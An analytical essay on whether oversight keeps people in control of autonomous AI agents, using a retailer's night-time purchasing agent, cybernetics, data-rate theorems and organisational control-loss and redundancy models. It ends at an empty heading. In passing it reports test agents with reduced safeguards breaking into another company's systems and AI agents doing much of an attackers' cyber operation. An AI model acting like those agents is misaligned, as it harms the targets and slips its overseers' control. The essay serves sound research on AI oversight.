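# Can Governance Keep People in Control of Autonomous Systems, or Does It Fragment Control?

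## What is in dispute

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools. Suppose a retailer runs one every night from ten until six to restock its shops. The agent reads stock levels, writes to suppliers and places orders, taking about forty actions an hour. It works under a policy, written by a committee, that lists the suppliers it may use and caps the price of any single order. The committee reviews the policy once a quarter. Between reviews the agent takes some 29,000 actions, and nobody at the retailer looks at most of them before they take effect.

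It is hard to say whether the committee controls the agent. The same question arises in automated trading, power grids and cloud services, where machines act continuously and the people responsible for them step in only now and then. Some writers think this kind of control is largely nominal, and that adding overseers can make it worse. Others think people can control a system without watching it, so long as they set its limits beforehand and can change them.

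### The terms

An autonomous system selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Both the retailer's agent and a far simpler program that trades shares by a fixed formula fit this definition. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a paper on agentic AI and the law, similarly defines autonomy in engineering terms as the absence of a human confirmation step between a model's text output and the function call that the surrounding software executes. Some official wording is stricter. Singapore's framework, which the same paper quotes, describes a system with the human "out of the loop" as one that has full control, with no option of human override. An autonomous system in the plain sense may well have an override, since the retailer can switch its agent off at any hour if someone is awake and knows of a reason to.

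Governance means the rules, institutions and technical controls by which people direct a system and answer for it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines it more narrowly, as the thinking that goes into writing rules for the use of systems and resources. The wider definition suits autonomous systems better, because a rule has little effect on an agent placing orders overnight if nothing enforces it at that hour. Technical controls also have gaps. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar, but Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, points out that this leaves open who may press it, when, and who is responsible if nobody does.

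Human agency here means people's ability to form intentions for a system, have it act on them, and change course when it does not. Much of this is the ordinary problem of delegation. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that legislatures can safely hand power to central banks and regulators because they can monitor those bodies, assess their performance and take the power back. The retailer's committee can do all of this too, but only during office hours. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* proposes that software should check whether the person behind a delegation can still redirect or revoke it at the moment the agent acts. Current authorization frameworks, it says, carry no such signal.

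Suppose that, over a quarter, the agent sends more and more of its orders to the supplier that replies fastest at night. Each order is under the ceiling and the supplier is on the list. By the end, the retailer depends on a single firm, which nobody there wanted. An intention gap is the difference between what those in charge of a system meant it to do and what happened.

The retailer might respond by having a second program monitor the agent and a compliance officer approve each change of supplier. Both are oversight layers, meaning added people, bodies or programs that check, approve or can stop what a system does. Layers give more people a say, which sometimes leads to fragmentation of control, where authority is split among several parties and none of them can steer the whole system in time. Dividing authority does not always have this effect. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin,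 Gordon and colleagues, 2026) defends the deliberate division of powers and distinguishes it from "ungoverned fragmentation", where accountability falls into a gap that nobody designed. With AI agents the gap can be physical, because, as Perez notes, a stop at one point may leave the activity running somewhere else.

### Autonomy and agency

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes autonomy from agency, two words people often use interchangeably. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and agency as "the capacity to act intentionally". Intention here loosely means whatever prompts an action, since some philosophers would deny that software has intentions. In the paper's example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has high autonomy because it can process thousands of sums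 in the background without anyone checking them, but low agency because there is almost nothing it can do. An agent with a browser, a code editor and a bank login that asks its user before every step has high agency but low autonomy.

Developers therefore choose how autonomous a system is. Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by the role left to the user, who may be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The retailer is an observer at night, but it could become an approver with the same model and tools if it paid night staff to approve the system's actions.

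Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities that make up agency, including representing the environment, pursuing goals, planning and learning. The seventh is autonomy, the capacity to exercise the other six without outside control. They therefore treat autonomy as part of agency, while Feng and colleagues treat it as something that can be adjusted separately. The disagreement is mostly about classification. A calculator left running all night takes no agency from anyone, and on either scheme you can infer little about how much a system can do from the fact that it runs unsupervised, and even less about how much agency people have lost.

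### How quickly each kind of control can act

Control over an autonomous system comes from several sources that work at very different speeds. The table gives rough orders of magnitude. Its last column shows how many actions the retailer's agent takes in the meantime, at forty actions an hour for eight hours a night.

| Who or what acts | Time scale | What it can do about the retailer's agent | The agent's actions in the meantime |
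|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic limits | Milliseconds to seconds | Block an order above the ceiling | None, if the check comes before the order |
| Operators | Minutes | Pause the agent | 10 in a quarter of an hour |
| Incident teams | Hours to days | Work out what happened, withdraw credentials, cancel orders | 640 in two nights |
| Audits and scheduled reviews | Months | Compare the logs with the policy and rewrite the policy | 29,000 in a quarter |
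| Legislation | Years | Change what any retailer may delegate | 350,000 in three years |

The figures mix two quantities. Audits are slow because of the intervention interval, the time between opportunities for people to correct a system. Most of the other rows reflect the response delay, the time from detecting a deviation to stopping or correcting it.

People set the automatic limits in advance, and a machine enforces them. Examples are the order ceiling and the rule behind a trading halt, which pauses trading automatically when prices move past a set threshold. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) proposes a similar control for companies that use AI, a gateway that permits, modifies or blocks each action within 100 milliseconds and passes ambiguous cases to a person. The design is theoretical and has not been tested. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi want it because they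 think people are too slow. They cite a report by the security firm CrowdStrike of AI-enabled movement through a network in 27 seconds, which leaves no time for a person to notice, evaluate, escalate and act. That figure is for attackers, and most of what the retailer has to worry about unfolds more slowly.

"Minutes" for operators may be optimistic, because it assumes that someone present recognises the problem and acts. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, with a marked stop button beside them that anyone could press, before a transit employee stopped the machine, and he died ten days later. An agent's misbehaviour recorded in a log file is much harder to notice than an accident like this one.

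Another difficulty for incident teams is that they can stop an intrusion without knowing what was behind it. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents being tested with reduced safeguards broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. According to Perez, OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

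Further down the table, the problem is that systems change while people are still examining them. Engin and colleagues argue that a parliament that checks the oversight of algorithmic systems once a session is reviewing a historical record. Legislation is even slower. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) recounts that work on the EU AI Act began before ChatGPT existed, and that the large general-purpose models behind such products took off while lawmakers were still designing the Act. Scholars of regulation call this lag the pacing problem.

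These controls differ in scope as well as speed. The order ceiling acts immediately, but it can only block orders that are too large. The committee is slow, but it can decide that the retailer should stop buying from a country altogether or should not be using an agent.

### Staying within bounds and setting direction

Discussions of control often treat two questions as one. The first is whether a system stays within the limits people have set for it, and the second is whether people still decide its direction.

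The retailer drifted towards a single supplier while every limit held, without anyone choosing that result. A limit can also fail without reducing the retailer's control over its purchasing. Suppose a software fault lets one order through at ten times the ceiling, and a buyer finds it at six in the morning, cancels it, and has the ceiling working again by noon.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction from the philosophy of action between proximal reasons, which bear on the action at hand, and distal reasons, which are the plans and values behind it. A self-driving car may respond correctly to proximal reasons, braking, merging and yielding exactly when it should, and still fail to follow a distal one, such as its driver's plan to arrive home safely rather than quickly.

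Writers disagree about how much direction people give up when they delegate. Chai and Railton observe that people still mostly supply the end goals of AI systems, while the systems form the sub-goals and plans, much as a passenger names the destination and the car finds the way. Rohde (2026), in *Delegation Without Living Governance*, thinks this division is less reassuring than it seems. He argues that a chief executive who sets the strategy has only nominal authority if an AI system carries it out through thousands of small decisions that nobody reviews. Which of them is right probably depends on how much the goal leaves open. A street address settles nearly everything a taxi passenger cares about, but an instruction to keep the shops stocked leaves the system to determine the suppliers, the terms and how much the business depends on one firm.

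A harder version of the worry is that people's intentions themselves change. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that a system can do just what people want and still erode their power over their present and future goals, because repeated dealings with it reshape what they want. A buyer who reads the agent's summary every morning, with the same supplier always at the top, may come to prefer that supplier. They support this claim with a conceptual argument and some simple simulations, and they have superhuman systems in mind, so the paper shows how people could lose agency but does not measure such a loss. Even so, this possibility means that asking people whether they are satisfied with a system will not settle whether they are directing it.

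### The two claims

Sceptics claim that occasional intervention cannot keep a continuously acting system to what people intended, and that further oversight tends to split authority and widen the gap between intention and behaviour. Rohde argues that rules written in advance cannot anticipate what a system will do in unforeseen conditions, and that a later investigation cannot undo the result. He calls such rules "necessary but insufficient" and wants oversight that operates while the system runs. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the claim that further oversight splits authority. Frimpong likewise says that he is not arguing against regulation, but against the assumption that regulation by itself brings control.

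The opposing claim is that people keep control if they set limits before the system acts, build in automatic stops, and can revise both. Baum and colleagues, who work in the philosophical tradition known as meaningful human control, describe a principal who specifies rules and values, and when the agent must hand a matter back to her. She later inspects what it did and refines the specification for the next round. They also allow people to step in during operation, on terms the specification sets beforehand. On this view, the retailer's committee wrote a flawed specification and checked too seldom, and it can fix both without approving any orders. Reviewing every action would also defeat the purpose of having an agent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) similarly argues that effective control need not require manual approval of every action, provided the limits still constrain the system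 when conditions change.

The sceptical claim has two independent parts, one about time and one about layers. If one manager had sole authority over the retailer's agent but checked it only four times a year, she would have no one to disagree with but would still act too late. If five departments watched the agent around the clock but each could stop only its own portion of the work, they would act in time but none could stop the whole agent. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi treat the mismatch in speed and the division of ownership as separate faults in corporate AI governance. Evidence against one part of the claim therefore does not weaken the other. A market in which trading halts work well would count against the claim about time, but would have no bearing on whether a bank with six risk committees can switch off a model.

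The two parts can also conflict in practice. The obvious way to fix slow oversight is to add something faster, but that adds another layer. Rohde's own proposal is a separate program that runs alongside the AI system, monitors it for drift and gives people a way to intervene. If the claim about layers is right, the retailer should decide, before installing this program, whether to follow it or the compliance officer when the two conflict.

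## The argument that occasional intervention cannot control a system that never stops

Most oversight follows the same order. People write the rules, engineers build a system that complies with them, and investigators look into whatever goes wrong. Rohde thinks this worked for factories and banks because inspectors and auditors could keep pace with them. He thinks it stops working once software makes the judgements. His argument for oversight that operates while a system runs has four premises:

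1. An agent makes thousands of decisions between one human check and the next, in sequences that no committee could reconstruct.
2. Harm usually comes from the sequence. Each decision may be defensible, but small shifts reinforce one another and the time left to correct them shrinks.
3. Rules written in advance do not cover situations that nobody foresaw.
4. An investigation afterwards cannot undo the outcome.

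The argument depends mostly on its premise about drift. If the retailer's agent made unrelated mistakes, a committee that met half as often would find twice as many bad orders each time, which is expensive but predictable. Waiting is much more dangerous if each mistake makes the next one larger or more likely. Rohde supports this premise with Charles Perrow's work on accidents in complex systems and Nancy Leveson's on system safety. According to Rohde, Leveson found that accidents typically come from inadequate constraints on a system's behaviour and seldom from broken components. That finding seems to support writing better limits at least as much as it supports supervising in real time.

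Rohde's one practical example is a cyber operation from a 2025 report by the AI company Anthropic, in which people chose the targets and approved escalation while AI agents carried out much of the work. He calls the example illustrative and writes that nobody intended the outcomes. But the people directing the agents were the attackers, and he names no result that they did not want. The case is therefore weak evidence that people lose control by delegating, though it is good evidence that they delegate a lot.

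### Calls for continuous oversight

Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi argue that people are too slow to intervene in events that last seconds, so enforcement must run as fast as the system it governs. They call this principle temporal parity. Most of their evidence comes from break-ins. In March 2026, for example, attackers put malicious code into two releases of LiteLLM, an open-source tool for working with AI models, and collected credentials for hours before anyone noticed. They estimate that their untested design could have detected the attack within five minutes.

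They also cite a survey in which organisations reported 82% confidence in governing their AI agents but actively monitored only 47.1% of them. The speed of human review hardly matters for the rest, because nobody is reviewing them.

In *Agile AI governance*, a World Economic Forum article, Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga argue that governance should adapt "continuously, not periodically" because the most serious operational risks appear after deployment, as systems adapt and interact with other systems. Their examples include a monitoring product from Cognizant, where Banifatemi works. They claim that companies with systematic monitoring have fewer delays, but give no figures.

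*We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, a Communications of the ACM blog post by the engineer Rahul Chandel, contrasts routing decisions that change every second with the quarterly audits that evaluate them. Chandel ran a platform that sent two million messages a second across 47 markets. His main complaint, however, is that legal reviews delayed new software for weeks and European requirements once stopped the whole operation for several weeks. Reviewers who can do that are clearly in control, even if they are slow and costly. When a reader objected that Chandel wanted AI to regulate itself, he replied that people would define the rules and the software would execute them, handing complex cases to a human expert.

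In *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'*, Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) also call for a move from occasional enforcement to continuous governance. But they warn that if people come to think only algorithms can supervise algorithms, the space for human action will keep shrinking. On their view, continuous oversight could keep an agent within bounds and still leave people with less say.

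In *The Moral Check*, Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026) contrast AI capabilities that grow exponentially with institutions that change linearly. Rohde worries about a different kind of growth, in which a particular system, once running, drifts from its operators' intentions at an increasing rate. Growth in capabilities from one generation of models to the next, over months and years, tells you little about whether that happens. Amin and colleagues put much of their trust in checks before release, where a failed test would halt the launch.

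### Wiener on delay

Rohde traces his argument to two founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. One of them, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* against the common belief that people can always intervene in a machine they have made. He warned that people may act too slowly to control their machines, as when a driver reacts too late and hits the wall even though the brakes work.

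Wiener also worried that people would be too slow to understand what machines were doing. He noted that checkers programs could outplay their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. People might work out how a machine had done its task only long after it had finished, when their criticism would come too late to prevent anything.

Wiener also distinguished the power to stop a machine from the knowledge of when to stop it. He compared an operator without that knowledge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand up because he cannot sense the position of his limbs. In another example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. The factory is not especially fast, and the owner could have saved the business by counting his unsold bottles once a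 month. Wiener's argument therefore supports shorter delays and better information, but it does not imply that every overseer must work at machine speed.

### Ashby's law

The other founder, W. Ross Ashby, set out the law of requisite variety. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) uses "variety" to mean the number of distinct possibilities, and presents regulation as a table. Each row is a disturbance, each column is a possible response by the regulator, and each cell holds the outcome. Ashby assumes that no outcome appears twice in a column, so a regulator that always makes the same response gets a different outcome for every disturbance.

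A regulator with three responses to nine disturbances can at best reduce the outcomes to three, because a given response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. In general, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c outcomes. Measured in logarithms, the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses. Similarly, a press photographer whose twenty subjects differ in light and distance needs a camera with at least twenty settings to make all the negatives alike.

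Rohde summarises Ashby's law as requiring a regulator to have "at least as much complexity and speed as the system it regulates", but the law does not include speed. Ashby describes it as a statement about which arrangements are possible in a rectangular table, and such a table does not represent time.

Speed does matter in Ashby's book, in two other ways. First, his table assumes that the regulator finishes its work before the outcome begins to take shape, as when a mouse reaches its hole before the cat's claws arrive. If the regulator can't do this, perfect regulation is impossible, and it must either get information sooner or accept imperfect results. Second, he shows that a regulator is limited by how much information it can carry in a given time. In one exercise, a ship's telegraph can signal one of nine engine speeds every five seconds, and the wheel can take one of fifty positions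 each second. Together they carry about 6.3 bits per second. Since that is normally enough to steer the ship, the gusts, traffic and shoals that threaten it normally amount to no more than that.

So a regulator must act before the outcome occurs, but it may be much slower than the system it regulates. Rohde's summary also overstates how complex the regulator must be. If the retailer accepts any of three outcomes, three responses are enough for nine disturbances. Ashby adds that the environment sometimes absorbs part of the disturbance, which further reduces the complexity required.

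Ashby's account of control, in the same chapter, suits the opponents of Rohde's argument better. He separates the regulator, which counters disturbances, from the controller, who chooses the target. If the regulator is perfect, the controller has complete control over the outcome without ever dealing with a disturbance. On this account, the retailer's committee needs only enough capacity to change the target when it wants to, but the machinery that enforces the target has to be fast. This depends on the regulator being good, and sceptics doubt that any set of rules and limits is good enough.

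Many regulators detect a disturbance only through the error it causes. The thermostat of a water bath responds to a cold flask only once the temperature drops. Ashby shows that such a regulator can never be perfect, because if it held the temperature exactly constant it would receive no information about disturbances. It uses small errors to prevent large ones. This works only where outcomes lie on a scale, as when an animal becomes thirsty well before it dies of thirst. A committee that reads the agent's logs once a quarter is this kind of regulator, and it can succeed if trouble starts small and grows slowly enough.

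### How long people can wait

How slowly trouble must grow can be put in simple mathematics. Suppose a deviation has size d₀ when it begins and grows in proportion to its own size, so that after time t it is

d(t) = d₀ · e^(at)

where a is the growth rate. People can tolerate any deviation up to size D. In the worst case the deviation starts just after a review, so nobody sees it until a full intervention interval has passed, and it continues to grow during the response delay. Call the interval T and the delay R. The deviation stays within tolerance only if d₀ · e^(a(T+R)) is less than D, and taking logarithms gives

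T + R < ln(D/d₀) / a

Suppose that the deviation doubles every hour and that people can tolerate 100 times its starting size. The growth rate is then ln 2, or about 0.69 per hour, and the deviation reaches the limit in about 6.6 hours. If someone reviews the system every six hours, people have less than 40 minutes to correct it. A daily review would let the deviation double 24 times, to about 17 million times its original size. Even the retailer's eight unattended hours each night would let it grow 256-fold.

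The result is very different if the deviation grows more slowly:

| Deviation doubles every | Longest interval plus delay, if people tolerate 100 times the starting size | The same, if they tolerate 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| Minute | 6.6 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| Hour | 6.6 hours | 3.3 hours |
| Day | 6.6 days | 3.3 days |
| Two weeks | 93 days | 47 days |

If the agent's dependence on one supplier doubled every two weeks, the committee would catch it at its quarterly review with two days left to respond. If the tolerance were ten times smaller, the committee would need to meet about twice as often. The growth rate matters far more, since halving it doubles the time available.

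The condition also distinguishes the interval from the response delay, which calls for continuous oversight tend to conflate. Monitoring a system all the time reduces the interval almost to nothing, but does not shorten the response delay. If an alarm rings at midnight and the manager arrives at nine, the response delay is at least nine hours. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi's gateway would remove both the interval and the delay for any action it blocked outright. For the ambiguous cases it passed to a person, the delay would be however long that person took.

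Reviewers also have to notice the deviation. If they miss anything smaller than ten times the starting size, a deviation may pass one review just below that level and keep growing until the next. It can then grow only tenfold before it exceeds the tolerance of 100 times the starting size, so the limit on the time between reviews falls from 6.6 hours to 3.3. Better instruments can therefore help as much as more frequent reviews.

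Sometimes no interval between interventions is short enough. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database, its first action already does more harm than people would tolerate. D is then smaller than d₀, the logarithm is negative, and only a check before the action could have prevented the loss. Rohde's fourth premise, that investigation cannot undo the outcome, is strongest in such cases. However, the premise supports blocking certain actions in advance. Even continuous supervision during operation would come too late if it worked by watching for results.

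### How much information control requires

Control theorists have a parallel result about information, called the data-rate theorem. Nair and Evans (2005), in *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates*, asked how much data must flow from a system to its controller for it to be possible to keep the system stable. Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter proved related results around the same time.

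In the simplest case, a single quantity is multiplied by a factor g at every step, apart from random disturbances and the controller's corrections. Suppose the controller knows only that the quantity lies within a range of width w. One step later, the range is g times as wide. If the controller then receives a message with M possible values, it can at best narrow the range to one of M equal parts. The remaining width is gw/M, which is smaller than w only if M is larger than g. The controller therefore needs more than log₂ g bits per step on average. If several quantities grow independently, their requirements add up.

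Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) showed in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that if a quantity grows by a factor of g per step, a controller with a fixed set of possible messages needs at least the whole-number part of g, plus one, to keep it stable. If the quantity grows by less than a factor of two per step, two possible messages are enough, or one bit per step.

Their method resembles an inspection routine. At most steps, the message indicates only whether the quantity is above or below zero, and the controller pushes it the other way. At fixed times, the message instead indicates whether the quantity is still within the expected bounds. If it is not, the controller stops making corrections and searches wider and wider ranges until it finds the quantity again. It needs this emergency mode because, as Nair and Evans had proved, a large enough disturbance will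 eventually push the quantity outside any fixed range.

These numbers are strikingly small. Controlling a deviation that doubles every hour requires about one bit an hour, or about 24 bits a day. That is equivalent to three typed characters, and any daily report contains more. Kostina and colleagues also show that their result extends to systems with a constant delay. The theorem therefore gives little support to the view that people cannot take in enough information to control a fast system, at least where only a few things can grow out of control.

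A system that counts as stable here may still be useless, because stability means only that the deviation does not grow without limit. In the one-bit case, if no disturbance is larger than B, the best guarantee is that the quantity eventually stays within B/(1 − g/2), where g is the growth factor. This bound is four times the largest disturbance for a growth factor of 1.5, 20 times for 1.9, and 200 times for 1.99. Similarly, a daily message of slightly more than 24 bits could in principle stabilise the hourly-doubling deviation, but a disturbance that arrived just after one message would be 17 million times larger by the next. Oversight therefore has to satisfy both the theorem's minimum on information and the earlier condition's maximum on time.

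The bits must also carry relevant information. The retailer's logs run to thousands of entries a week, but if nobody adds up each supplier's share, the committee learns nothing about the drift. People's attention also varies, and is thinner at night and during holidays. *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels* (Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2009) derives the conditions for stability when the capacity of the feedback channel changes over time. Such a channel matches a human overseer's position more closely than a steady flow of messages does.

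### Instability matters more than continuous operation

The condition depends on the growth rate being positive. A deviation that shrinks by itself never exceeds its starting size, so people can leave it for as long as they like. A system whose growth factor is below one needs no information from a controller to stay within bounds.

The retailer's agent probably has both kinds of deviation. If it orders too much milk one night, it reads higher stock levels the next night and orders less, so the error disappears whether or not anyone looks at the logs. Its preference for the fastest supplier may instead grow, because a supplier that gets more orders can afford more night staff, replies even faster and attracts further orders. The agent runs for the same hours in both cases, but only the supplier preference needs a review before a certain date.

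Steady drift lies between the two. Wiener's bottle factory adds the same number of bottles to its stock every day, so the safe interval between checks is the space left in the warehouse divided by the daily surplus. With room for 90,000 bottles and a surplus of 1,000 a day, the owner has 90 days. Checking monthly would be ample, but leaving it for six months would be disastrous.

The argument does not hold for every system that runs all the time. A thermostat can run for years without anyone checking it, while a program that runs for an hour a day could do great damage if its errors doubled every minute. The sceptics are right about deviations that reinforce themselves and double quickly compared with the time between reviews. Neither Rohde nor Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi estimate a growth rate for any such deviation. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite an attacker who moved through a network in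 27 seconds, but that speed does not show whether an agent's departures from its instructions grow, stay constant or die out.

The mathematics is also only a rough guide to companies, markets and AI agents. It assumes a single measurable quantity that grows at a constant rate, and few things about an organisation behave like that. A supplier with 1% of the retailer's orders can grow at most 100-fold before it has all of them, so its growth must slow down, and the formula would exaggerate the later stages. The formula would be too optimistic if a software update or a new tool raised the growth rate overnight, because the committee's estimate would then be out of date. People outside the formal process also make corrections. For example, a warehouse manager might ring head office because the same lorry keeps turning up.

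A harder problem is that intentions often cannot be expressed as quantities. The committee cannot work out D from "Keep the shops stocked without depending too much on anyone", and two members might well disagree about whether the retailer has already passed it. Ashby ran into a similar difficulty when he applied his law to politics, because nobody can count the variety of a country. He claimed that Hitler's power to regulate Germany was only that of one man, but conceded that this had yet to be tested.

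The most useful number for a self-reinforcing deviation is its doubling time, which people can measure only by observing the deviation at least twice while it is still small. With quarterly reviews, two observations take at least three months. The committee could measure the doubling time of a slow drift towards one supplier at that pace, but a deviation that doubled every hour would far exceed any tolerance before the second review.

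## The argument that added oversight splits control

Frimpong's Governance Inversion Hypothesis is that adding oversight can leave an organisation with less control over its AI systems than it had before. To make up for a committee that meets too seldom, the retailer could appoint a risk officer, require its lawyers to sign off changes to the agent's permissions, and hire an outside auditor. Any of them might notice the drift towards one supplier before the committee did, but if the hypothesis is right, the retailer could still end up with less control.

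He separates governance formalisation, meaning visible structures such as committees, ethics policies and compliance reports, from governance control, meaning an organisation's actual ability to decide how a system behaves and when to deploy or change it. Under regulatory pressure, he argues, formalisation can rise while control falls. He describes four mechanisms and attaches a proposition to each:

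| Mechanism | Proposition | How it might look at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation of authority | Regulatory pressure adds formal structures and disperses operational decisions | Purchasing, legal and IT each own some of the agent's permissions, and nobody can change them all |
| Symbolic expansion | Visible structures grow faster than operational control | An ethics panel reviews the agent but cannot veto anything |
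| Externalisation of control | Reliance on outside AI suppliers separates responsibility from control | A vendor updates the model overnight, and the retailer answers for the orders |
| Authority paralysis | Layers of procedure make intervention slower and less coherent | A night manager sees a problem but needs three signatures to pause the agent |

Frimpong offers two more propositions. Organisations are more likely to lose control if they add formal structures without concentrating operational authority. The effect should also be stronger where the AI is complex, outside suppliers provide much of it, and internal overseers have little real authority. Frimpong is thinking mainly of banks, hospitals, insurers and public agencies, which already have several oversight departments. The hypothesis would largely not apply to a retailer with one purchasing team and software it wrote itself.

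Sociologists had long observed that organisations adopt formal structures to look legitimate and then carry on as before, a pattern they call decoupling. Frimpong makes the stronger claim that expanding oversight itself erodes control. Only two of his mechanisms support that claim directly. Dividing permissions among departments and requiring more signatures for a shutdown both reduce what an organisation can do. An ethics panel that nobody listens to wastes time but leaves control roughly where it was. A company loses control to a vendor mainly by buying the vendor's model, although Frimpong adds that complicated rules also push companies towards outside compliance tools.

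Nobody has yet tested the hypothesis. Frimpong calls his propositions exploratory and suggests that researchers build an index of the gap between formal governance and actual control. They would need to separate cause from effect, because regulators presumably regulate most heavily the organisations whose systems are hardest to control. A survey could therefore find that organisations with more committees have less control, even if every committee helped. The proposition about concentrating authority is also nearly true by definition, since Frimpong treats dispersed authority both as a cause of inversion and as one of its signs. A better test would compare how long organisations take to switch off a system before and after new rules apply to them.

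Frimpong does not oppose regulation itself. He advises managers to give someone a clear veto and direct access to technical information, and to negotiate audit rights with vendors. He wants regulators to check whether an organisation can suspend a system, as well as whether it has filled in the paperwork. The older models behind his argument help show which kinds of oversight he favours.

### Losses along a chain

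Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that firms cannot grow indefinitely because the people at the top lose control as the hierarchy gains levels. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass a story or a picture along a line, each working from the previous person's version. In one, eighteen people redrew an owl in turn, and the drawing ended up as a recognisable cat.

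Williamson defined control as the fraction α of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. If the fraction is the same at every step, the control that remains at the bottom of an organisation with n levels is

A = α^(n−1)

The exponent is n − 1 because six levels have five steps between them. If each step preserves 90% of what the superior intended, five steps preserve 0.9⁵, or 59%.

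Removing levels also has a drawback, because each remaining manager must supervise more people. A hundred workers need three levels if each manager supervises ten people and four if each supervises five, but a manager with five people can pay more attention to each.

The model assumes that nobody further down corrects a garbled message. In *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) defend this assumption because it would be odd for an instruction that the first manager misunderstood to reach the worker correctly. They go further than Williamson and argue that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a stable environment, meaning that those at the top no longer have enough information to diagnose what is wrong. They support this with a computer simulation, which shows only what follows from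 their assumptions. In practice, superiors can often bypass the chain of managers. The retailer's committee can look at last night's orders and see whether one firm received most of them, however many managers misread the policy.

Evidence from real organisations suggests that the loss depends on what people are passing down. *Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy* analysed 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments to compare behaviour control, where superiors supervise how people work, with output control, where they measure results. Behaviour control showed almost no consistency from one level to the next, but output control passed through three levels with relatively little loss. An instruction to the retailer's buyers to "be prudent about suppliers" would probably be lost on the way down, while "no supplier gets more than 30% of orders" would probably reach them intact.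 If engineers put the 30% rule into the software, the same rule applies to the agent however many managers are above it.

The position of an oversight layer also matters. An auditor who reports directly to the committee after reading the agent's logs does not add a step to the chain. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* simulated organisations of 3 to 11 levels and examined several remedies, including a second hierarchy alongside the first.

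Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky applied the same kind of multiplication to government in *Implementation*, their book about a US Economic Development Administration programme. They counted 70 clearances, points where somebody had to agree before the programme could proceed. If each has a 99% chance of going through, the chance that all of them do is 0.99⁷⁰, or about 49%. At 95% each, it falls below 3%.

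This makes it surprising that any federal programme succeeds, but many do. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, re-examined the model and concluded that its result depends on its assumptions, that its probabilities have no empirical basis, and that it fits only one special case of how programmes are carried out. He notes that Elinor Bowen had already relaxed the assumption that clearances are independent. Small changes to the assumptions give a very different result. If officials can ask a second time after a refusal, and the second request is as likely to succeed as the first, each clearance goes through 99.99% of the time and all 70 go through 99.3% of the time. If they bundle the 70 clearances into ten packages, each with a 99% chance, all ten go through 90% of the time.

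For an autonomous system, the effect of an extra approval also depends on what the approval is for. Pressman and Wildavsky's officials needed agreement to get something done. If the retailer's agent needed 70 approvals to place an order, about half the orders would never go out and the shops would run short, but the agent would not be out of control. If the night manager needed 70 approvals to stop the agent, it would keep running about half the time when she wanted it to stop. An extra approval therefore strengthens control when the system needs it to act and weakens control when people need it to intervene. Frimpong's warning about paralysis concerns approvals needed to intervene.

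### How many people it takes to stop a system

The political scientist Martin Landau argued for extra layers in 1969. He thought overlap between public agencies, which reformers usually treated as waste, could make government more reliable, much as spare parts do for machines.

The engineering idea goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who was trying to build a dependable computer from thousands of undependable vacuum tubes. In 1956, as Downer (2009) recounts in *When Failure is an Option*, von Neumann proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the majority answer, so that the whole could be more reliable than any of its parts.

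Suppose three people can oversee the retailer's agent at night, and each independently acts in time with probability 0.9 when something goes wrong. If any one of them can stop the agent, it keeps running only when all three fail, which has a probability of 0.1³, so a stop succeeds 99.9% of the time. If all three must agree, a stop succeeds with probability 0.9³, or 72.9% of the time, which is worse than the 90% the retailer would get with one overseer. If any two can stop it, a stop succeeds 97.2% of the time.

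Letting any one overseer stop the agent increases the number of needless stops. Suppose each overseer needlessly stops the agent on 2% of nights. With one overseer, the retailer loses about two nights in a 90-night quarter. With three who can each act alone, it loses about five. After a few mornings with empty shelves, the purchasing director may well insist that all three agree, which would almost eliminate needless stops but reduce successful ones to 72.9%. The two-person rule is a reasonable compromise, with a needless stop about once every two years.

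In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, Heimann (1993) built on Landau's work to develop a theory of how organisations become reliable, and applied it to the loss of the space shuttle. A launch decision can go wrong in the same two ways, since an agency can launch an unsafe shuttle or ground a safe one.

Real institutions often combine these rules. House and Senate committees both oversee the US Department of Agriculture, so either can raise an alarm. But both must agree to legislation that curbs the department, and each may leave the supervising to the other.

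### Faults that overseers share

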